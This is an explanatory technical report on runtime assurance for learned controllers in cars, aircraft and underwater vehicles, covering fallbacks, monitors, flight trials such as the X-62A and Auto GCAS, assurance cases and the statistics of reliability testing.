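Someone who is not already driving has to notice the takeover request, look at the road, work out what is happening and take the controls. Measurements of drivers' reactions to hazards leave out most of this work, so they cannot establish how long a safe takeover requires. If it took 10 seconds, a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 200 m before the person took control.

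The person may also have stopped paying attention. The Uber test car in the Tempe crash had a human operator at the wheel to intervene, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a mobile phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip. Although one crash cannot show how often this happens, it shows that a person in the driving seat is not necessarily a reliable fallback.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The technical requirements include safe fallback strategies, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

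*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the UN rules distinguish between systems that need a "fallback user", who must resume control on request, and systems that do not. A system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for the minimal risk condition. A May 2026 amendment proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. A camera could check where someone is looking, but that would not show whether they understood the situation.

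The rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops, according to draft guidance summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. SAE proposed clarifying that systems must aim for a safe, legal stopping place after leaving their operational design domain, whether or not they have a fallback user, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

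SAE also identified a gap in the reporting requirements. Manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that this does not cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with others on the way. A robotaxi that stopped in a busy junction or hit somebody while pulling over might therefore count as a success under this requirement, although other reporting rules could still apply to the collision.

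### Landing without a pilot

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its final fallback has to include a landing. Garmin's Autoland does this when a pilot becomes incapacitated. Passengers can press a button, and the system then chooses an airport, flies there, communicates with air traffic control and the passengers, lands, and shuts down the engine.

Aviation regulators have approved Autoland on several aircraft. *Embraer's Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in August 2026, US, European and Brazilian regulators certified a business jet equipped with it. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) reported in September that the US regulator had also certified it for a single-engine turboprop.

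Autoland shows that a fallback can perform a long, complicated task without a learned controller. Engineers can write explicit, traceable rules for choosing a runway and following a path to it. A learned controller could fly the normal mission, with a conventional system like this available to land the aircraft.

Autoland's certification alone would not make such a combination safe. The system is designed to take over from a pilot who can no longer fly, whereas a failing learned controller might hand over an aircraft that is in a steep dive or too low to recover. Engineers would have to work out the landing system's recoverable set and ensure that a fault in the navigation data did not cause errors in both systems.

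### Keeping the mission recoverable

A command can leave a vehicle safe but make its mission impossible. For example, a delivery car might take a clear road but use too much fuel on it to reach its destination. An ordinary safety check would allow this because the car could still stop without hitting anything.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks both kinds of recoverability. The simulated car must visit required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach a goal before its fuel runs out. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the car's position and mission progress several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if, in every predicted state, the car is within its safety limits and can still complete the mission. Otherwise, a fallback follows the lane and slows the car.

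The team inserted faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted fuel, and ran each monitor 108 times.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex check of vehicle safety | 44% | 0% |
| Mission check of the present state | 44% | 41% |
| Vehicle and mission check of predicted states | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex check missed every mission fault because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The check of the present state detected many faults but often reacted too late to save the mission. Looking further ahead left more time to react. With the full monitor, the system completed 52 per cent of missions when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72 per cent when it looked four steps ahead, with little further gain at eight.

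In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a neural network trained for motorway driving supplied the commands. It completed 28 per cent of missions alone, 25 per cent with a vehicle-safety check and 75 per cent with the full monitor. The benefit therefore did not depend on the original rule-based planner, although both tests were run only in simulation.

The full monitor's remaining failures came largely from the fallback. In the main experiment, the fallback had activated in all 30 failed runs, and in 24 of them the car broke its vehicle-safety limits. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system mainly needs stronger recovery manoeuvres, though detection was late or absent in nine of the failures.

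The monitor also does not check whether the fallback could recover from the state in which it would take over, a condition that a Simplex guarantee requires. It predicts only what will happen if the car follows the proposed command, so it can reject a bad command and hand control to a fallback that is already unable to keep the car safe.

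## What have trials on aircraft, cars and underwater vehicles shown?

In most of the missions that Tsai and Hariri's full monitor failed to save, it detected the fault in time but the recovery went wrong. Tests of separate parts can miss such failures, so engineers also test complete systems that combine a learned component, a monitor and a response.

### The Collins Aerospace and Boeing taxiing demonstration

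In a demonstration during the first phase of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, put monitors around a neural network on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Like TaxiNet, the network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents this approach as a way to operate safely with components that current methods cannot certify. The design, which followed an industry standard for drones, had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid stopping it unnecessarily.

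Cofer describes four monitors. Three of them estimate the cross-track error without using the network.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS measures | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
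| Network confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To help the aircraft recover after slowing or halting |

The GPS and inertial monitors drift because they add up small errors. An error of 0.05 m/s in the measured sideways velocity puts the position off by 3 metres after a minute. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts it off by 18 metres in the same time, because the error builds up first in the velocity and then in the position. The vision monitor measures position directly, so the system uses it to reset the GPS estimate. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate from the other two and can cover only short gaps.

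A selector continually picks the monitor that is most confident in its estimate. A contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based on the aircraft's position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing causes little disruption in response to a possible false alarm. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor to become more certain. The network-confidence monitor helps to decide when a temporary intervention can end. This is safe only if the system also requires the aircraft's position to be acceptable, because a confident network could otherwise restart an aircraft that is heading for the edge.

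The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matches them. The proof does not cover the monitors' accuracy, so a correct selector will still choose the GPS monitor when that monitor is wrong but reports high confidence.

The team tried to provoke unsafe behaviour by training a network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, with and without the monitors. With the monitors, the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. When a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon, the system slowed or halted the aircraft because of its predicted cross-track error.

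The afternoon comparison is good evidence that the monitors changed the outcome in that case. But Cofer reports no success rate or false alarm rate, so we can't tell how often the system stopped needlessly. The chosen times of day suggest that the runs took place in a simulator, though neither Cofer nor Collins Aerospace specifies the location. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at NASA's Ames Research Center.

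A later demonstration applied the same approach to collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a neural planner and a conventional backup planner that each propose a route around another aircraft. The assurance software predicts both routes and the other aircraft's path, assesses the separation, and selects a plan. The team tested it with different encounter angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network, but the paper gives no numerical results. In a separate mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, engineers found an unintentional flaw of the kind backup planners are meant to handle. The network sometimes failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

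### NASA's centreline tracking

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) designed a monitor around a map of where a taxiing network works and where it fails. They ran their system, which had the same main parts as TaxiNet, in a flight simulator.

Each simulated taxi run took about three minutes. Testing every combination of five conditions at ten values each would take 100,000 runs, or about 208 days on one simulator. NASA's SYSAI software avoids this by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and choosing the most informative next run, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

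The researchers counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline, a much looser limit than Boeing's 1.5 metres. They analysed a network trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It performed adequately in the morning and best around noon. Its success rate dropped after 2 p.m. because the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway.

He and Schumann turned such findings into rules for a runtime monitor, which reads its signals once a second. One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., although performance starts to fall at 2 p.m. Another limits how long the aircraft can stay to the right of the line while pointing further right, for example to 10 seconds. At 5 m/s and a heading error of 10 degrees, an aircraft would drift 8.7 metres in that time. Other rules check that the network's estimates neither freeze nor jump about.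 The monitor tolerates short, infrequent violations to avoid too many false alarms.

When a rule fails, the monitor looks for another network before using the fallback. The researchers had two networks, one that performed very well overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, and another that was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second when it detects dirt on one of those parts of the lens. This keeps the aircraft moving in conditions where a single-network system would have to stop.

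Some of the switching rules depend on the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which the monitor takes from the network's own output. A network that misjudges the aircraft's position could therefore cause the monitor to choose the wrong network. He and Schumann add GPS as a cross-check but do not treat its measurements as verified. They say the monitor assures that the newly selected network performs safely, but this assurance can be no better than the simulated runs on which the rules are based. They report how the networks performed, but not how often the monitor switched correctly, missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

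### Underwater vehicles and cars

A Vanderbilt University design for an underwater vehicle uses a learned component to detect faults in the vehicle, and an assurance monitor to check that detector. Without the monitor, a wrong diagnosis could make a healthy vehicle change its behaviour or abandon its mission.

The vehicle still needs a safe response after a doubtful diagnosis is rejected, because rejecting it does not identify the correct one. Surfacing might be enough in open water but would be impossible under ice.

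Bansal and colleagues and Terrosi and colleagues tested complete car systems in driving simulators. Results can change a lot outside a simulator. Jäger and colleagues found that a switching rule for their delivery robot never failed in simulation but often failed on the real robot. Robotaxis have driven far more on real roads, where the fallbacks of both Cruise and Waymo caused trouble.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

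Learned controllers have flown the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in trials. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agency's air combat agents went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from two programmes flew the aircraft on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Their opponents were simulated, but the agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

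In 2023, agents flew dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, leaving a pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

The trials relied on several layers of protection:

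- The developers trained the agents in billions of simulated engagements and added rules against overloading the airframe before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.
- The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on engagements later.
- The team set conditions for breaking off an engagement, including a minimum altitude of about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres), as Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes.
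- An automatic system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, explains that when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.
- The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves.

The safety trips amount to a Simplex switch with a human as the final fallback. They monitor the aircraft's state and do not assess whether the agent is competent. They date from the late 1990s, long before anyone flew a learned agent on this aircraft, and the 2022 upgrade left them unchanged. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the trip system let engineers modify an agent and fly it again within hours. This is possible because the safety argument does not depend on the main controller. In Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, the head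 of the Test Pilot School, James Valpiani, said it allowed the school to test "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly".

Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that there were 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and that the pilots never had to take over. Kohler adds that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Since a safety trip hands the aircraft to a pilot, these statements may mean that no trip occurred, or only that no pilot chose to intervene. A count of automatic trips would show which is true.

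Even if there were no interventions of either kind, 21 flights would be a small sample. That record would be consistent with an intervention on up to about 13 per cent of flights, assuming the flights were independent and equally risky. The risk varied, however, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights. Officials kept the dogfight results secret, so outsiders cannot compare safety with performance.

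Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent flying the X-62A has since carried out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, using an infrared sensor on the aircraft instead of simulated target data. This matters for monitoring because a real sensor can mislead an agent in ways that simulated data may not. The company does not report how often the safety system or a pilot intervened. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes another project, in which student test pilots helped to shape an agent for evading missiles.

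### A safety filter in flight

The X-62A's safety trips take control away abruptly. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that takes control gradually, which they tested on the same aircraft over five flights in September 2024. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

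The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin, h, during it. The weight on the backup is λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how sharply the filter intervenes. If β is 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup 5 per cent of the control and a margin of 1 gives it 37 per cent. At a margin of zero, the backup has full control. The safety proof relies on this, because the backup can keep the aircraft safe from any state where the margin is zero or more. Unlike the barrier-function filters described earlier, this one does not have to solve an optimisation problem.

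The filter enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force, separately and in combination, while a pilot tried to break them. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In another, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden area while the filter held the aircraft parallel to the area's boundary.

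The team reports success in all 14 tests, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter restricted the g-force it commanded, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. The aircraft also oscillated near the altitude limits as control switched between the pilot and the backup. In some tests it lost speed rapidly. The filter's model left out changes in airspeed, and none of its limits covered them, so the proof did not rule this out.

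A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. The filter would treat a learned controller's commands in the same way, but such a controller might reach the limits more often or in different combinations. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a safety filter with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A. The researchers tuned the filter's parameters until it prevented violations. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes more recent tests of rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users.

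*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate a warning for test pilots, who need enough time to abandon a manoeuvre before it becomes dangerous. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone flight tests in which a monitor assesses risk independently of the autopilot and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

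The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has taken control of aircraft in ordinary service. The US Air Force fielded it in 2014, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*. Singletary and colleagues call ground collision the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness in hard turns and then fly a working aircraft into the ground.

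Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces the research to F-16 experiments in the 1980s, and NASA later adapted the idea to small drones and light aircraft.

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 440 metres of height before it is level if its pull-up follows an arc with a radius of 1,500 metres. Each second of delay before the pull-up adds another 177 metres to the loss, so a delay of two and a half seconds doubles it. An automatic system can react within that time even if the pilot is unconscious.

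Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16's collision avoidance system has saved "a number of lives". This is stronger evidence than a demonstration because the emergencies were real. It shows that software can recognise a specific danger, override the pilot and complete a recovery.

Auto GCAS guards human pilots, so its results are not evidence that learned controllers are safe. A faulty network may keep issuing plausible commands after it fails, whereas an unconscious pilot usually stops giving sensible ones. The system also covers only one type of accident, with a well-defined danger and a standard recovery, and does not need to assess whether the pilot is competent. A monitor for a learned controller could use the same protection against hitting the ground, but the controller could still fail in many other ways.

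### Few hours and few comparisons

Auto GCAS has been in service for years, but the trials with learned components have been short, and their engineers chose the conditions. Collins Aerospace picked lighting in which its networks were bound to perform poorly, and the X-62A flew in controlled airspace with safety pilots on board. Such trials are a sensible start, but they do not show how often a monitor would intervene in routine use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 ends in failure, engineers would need about 3,000 independent flights without a failure, all with the same system in representative conditions.

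Most of the trials also lack a comparison with the monitor switched off. When a monitored flight ends safely, the monitor may have prevented an accident, or the controller may not have needed help. Collins Aerospace could tell which by repeating a run without monitors. Nobody can responsibly do that with a crewed fighter at low altitude, so the trials on the most realistic machines provide the least evidence of what the monitor contributed.

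## How is the safety of such a system argued?

Trials of learned controllers have been too short to establish safety on their own, so engineers combine the results with proofs, analyses and expert reviews in an assurance case. The case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Some of the evidence, such as tests and proofs, comes from the design stage, and some can come from monitoring the system in operation.

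*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) lists several fields that already use such arguments, including British nuclear plants, British military aircraft and American medical devices. Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a tree diagram with claims in rectangles, the reasoning that connects them in parallelograms and evidence in circles.

### A short case for the braking car

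In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s switches to its fallback about 42.5 m from a stationary obstacle. The top claim of its assurance case could be that, on dry roads, no command from the learned controller can make the car hit a stationary obstacle. The reasoning is that the fallback always takes over while the car can still stop. Four claims support this.

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
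|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Every 0.3 seconds, the car measures its speed and its distance from any obstacle to within a stated error | Sensor tests in varied light, analysis of worst-case timing |
| Switch | The fallback takes control if the car might otherwise be unable to stop by the next check | Proof of the switching rule, code traced to the rule, tests of the code |
| Fallback | The car brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops | Track tests with worn brakes and a full load, analysis of brake faults |
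| Conditions | The road is dry, obstacles are stationary and stopping in the lane is safe | Weather limits on operation, road surveys, studies of following traffic |

None of these claims is about the neural network's accuracy. The safety case doesn't need a competence monitor either, though engineers can add one to start the fallback early. The safety case must also include a claim about false alarms, because every needless emergency stop risks a rear-end collision.

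The conditions need as much evidence as the machinery. In the Cruise crash, the false assumption was that pulling over suited the scene.

### Retraining without reopening the argument

Because the argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, engineers can retrain it and keep the same assurance case. An argument based on driving experience lacks this advantage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that each software update, which may come weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience". In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance*, written for NASA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) consider runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual practice of building trust in software through a rigorous development process.

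Engineers can leave the case closed after retraining only if several conditions hold:

- The network's commands reach the brakes and steering only through the switch.
- The switch and the fallback work whatever the network commands and however often it retries, and they do not use its outputs.
- The new network cannot delay or crash the computer that runs the switch and the fallback.
- The car keeps the same sensors, brakes, maximum acceleration and operational design domain.
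- No figure in the case depends on the old network's failure rate, or on how many of its errors a monitor caught.
- The new network does not trigger the fallback much more often.

The last condition matters because no fallback is perfectly reliable. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses. If the old network triggers it once every 1,000 hours, the fallback fails once every 10 million hours on average. If the new network triggers it once every 10 hours, the fallback fails once every 100,000 hours, even though the switch and fallback have not changed.

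The collision-avoidance networks studied by Christensen and colleagues compress a table of advisories that is also their specification. Comparing a network's output with every entry in the table and storing corrections for its errors therefore amounts to exhaustive verification, and other researchers have published an assurance case for an earlier version on this basis. After retraining, engineers have to repeat the comparison and replace the stored corrections, but the reasoning stays the same. The comparison covers only the points in the table. For the earlier version, the continuous regions between points were also checked, but only for fixed aircraft speeds.

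### Fitting the argument to a standard

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. It describes how to keep such a function within safe bounds using a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must assure these parts to a level that matches the hazard, but the complex function can remain unverified. The first edition (2017) was for drones, and Collins Aerospace followed it in the taxiing demonstration. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes that edition and its 2021 successor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance.

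Other standards predate this approach. MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria, implicitly assumes that engineers can verify a control function directly. Its reasoning has the form

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft.

Rowanhill and colleagues looked for a way to apply the handbook to a neural controller behind a safety filter. Their argument has the form

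simpler controller properties + verified filter + simpler vehicle properties → safe aircraft.

They examined the handbook's sections on system safety and on computer systems, and found two criteria that a complex neural controller could not easily meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the integrated system. For both, the team replaced direct verification of the network with an argument about the filter:

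1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. If the aircraft satisfies the filter's barrier functions now, the filter can find a command that keeps it doing so at the next step.
3. The barrier functions correctly represent the safety limits, and the filter can satisfy all of them at once.
4. The software carries out the filter's calculation correctly and on time.

The team counts 51 pieces of evidence that a developer would need. Proofs and mathematical analysis form the largest group, with 11 items, while "performance analysis and testing" has only one. The third step is especially demanding because developers have to justify their models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind, check the derivation of each barrier function and test unusual cases in simulation. Several of the same researchers analysed the hazards of such a controller in *Systems Theoretic Process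 Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022).

The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. For instance, a filter that enforces a minimum altitude cannot support a claim that the aircraft will not run out of fuel. The argument also depends on the aircraft carrying out the filter's commands correctly, which it did not quite do for g-force in the X-62A filter tests.

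The team worked with an abstract design and did not collect the 51 items for a real aircraft. They also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. Their work shows how a developer could make the argument, but not whether an airworthiness authority would accept it.

### How much testing would be enough

Rowanhill and colleagues justify runtime assurance partly by stating that traditional verification would take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The study they cite measures testing in miles, not hours, but the number of hours needed would still be impractical.

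If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. This gives

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show a rate below one failure per billion hours. If one failure occurs during the test, they need about 4.7 billion hours.

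Aviation limits each type of failure that could destroy an aircraft to about one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain this figure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should expect none in its lifetime, each can occur at most about once per billion hours. Demonstrating such a low rate by testing would take 300 times as many hours as the fleet flies in its lifetime.

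Fatal car crashes are more frequent, but still too rare for a quick test. The research organisation RAND gives a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

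Passing a short test gives engineers very little new evidence that a system is safe. Suppose an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to fail once per billion hours or once per 100,000 hours. Even at the second rate, which is 10,000 times too high, the system would have a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 hours without a failure. If it does, the engineer's confidence in the lower rate should rise only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. In the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Strigini recalls making this argument about airliners with Littlewood in 1993.

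In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli find that models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults cannot remove the need for excessive testing. Combining tests with other evidence could support a stronger claim, but according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), how to do this in a statistically sound way is an open question.

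### The two-channel argument

If two channels, tested separately, each fail on one demand in 1,000, they will both fail on one demand in a million only if their failures are independent. A situation that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other, so multiplying the two figures can understate how often the system fails.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by having engineers estimate the probability that the second channel contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often the channel fails. The idea arose from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so assessors required only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

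Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both A and B fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it doesn't affect A's chance of failing on a particular demand.

Therefore

probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B,

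where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

Some faults could affect both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for these faults. With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000. Reducing p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each would lower their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C would not change.

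Engineers will not know p_A and p_B exactly. If they are 95 per cent confident in a limit on p_A and 90 per cent confident in a limit on p_B, they can be at least 85 per cent confident in the product of those limits as a limit on p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby quote a summary of this rule: "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

For a controller with a monitor, the bound becomes

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × p,

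where F is the controller's failure rate, p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect and M is the rate of failures from parts they share. Suppose the braking car's controller fails dangerously once every 1,000 hours, and the probability that its danger check is imperfect is 1 in 1,000. If shared parts cause one failure per million hours, the bound is two failures per million hours. But if both rely on one camera that misleads them every 10,000 hours, the bound rises to about 101 per million hours, and even perfect software in the danger check would hardly lower it.

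This argument needs an estimate of F, so engineers have to redo the calculation after retraining, even though p stays the same. The argument also covers only missed failures, so they have to make a separate claim about false alarms, which the monitor alone causes.

A monitor can also work perfectly and still respond to the wrong thing. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The readings were genuine, but a monitor, as specified, treated roll rates that high as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main instruments during the recovery. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the real danger varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure how reliable the match is and cannot claim it is perfect.

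The argument does not work when the second channel is a learned competence monitor, because engineers already know that the monitor makes mistakes. This means p is 1, and the bound is no lower than it would be without a monitor. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it is equivalent to perfection in practice. Existing learned monitors fall far short of this. In Dario and colleagues' landing test, even three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors.

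Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents, but Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment showed that after retraining, engineers have to remeasure the share of failures it misses. To claim a very low failure rate, they need a simple, verified danger check, with the competence monitor as an addition.

### From a safety target to a requirement on a network

Some safety arguments depend on how well a network performs. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works out how accurate the network must be in a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images during each approach, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.

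The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability q, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This meets the target as long as q is no more than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which would give a failure probability of 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the permitted level. With a safety margin on the accuracy of the estimate, checking the network's average error rate would take at least 26,393 independent images.

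But successive video frames are not independent. Suppose that on one approach in ten, perhaps because of glare, a network misses the sign in all 12 images, and that on the other nine it detects the sign in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

Pai accepts that the frames are correlated and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must still test the complete system on realistic image sequences. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would give 95 per cent confidence that the system meets its target. That number is achievable because the target is modest, which it can be because pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves. If a missed sign could destroy the aircraft, the same reasoning would again require billions of hours of testing.

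### Arguments that continue in operation

Developers sometimes have to deploy a system before they have good operational evidence for its assurance case. Jaradat and Punnekkat therefore propose checking design assumptions while the system operates (*Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*). An assurance case that is updated with such evidence is called dynamic. Confidence in its claims falls when the evidence supporting them weakens.

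In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed a way to calculate that confidence. They had used reachability analysis to prove that an underwater vehicle could inspect a pipeline without losing track of it or hitting an obstacle. The proof covered a model of the vehicle and depended on assumptions that might fail at sea. Three of these assumptions always matter: the vehicle starts in a state the proof covers, it moves as the model predicts, and it perceives the pipeline to within a known error.

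Other assumptions matter only in certain situations. If the vehicle reports an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance accurate, and if it reports none, there must be none. Checking only the relevant assumptions keeps the system from losing confidence needlessly. However, the team's printed formula swaps the assumptions about false and missed obstacles, so a monitor built from it would not check for missed obstacles exactly when the vehicle reported a clear path.

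Each assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. The system then combines these estimates. Suppose the braking car is 95 per cent confident that the road has enough grip and 90 per cent confident that its distance measurement is accurate. The proof needs both assumptions. If they are independent, the combined confidence is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

If the two assumptions are not independent, the probability that both hold could be from 0.85, when they never fail together, to 0.90, when the measurement is wrong every time the grip is poor. Treating them as independent makes little difference here.

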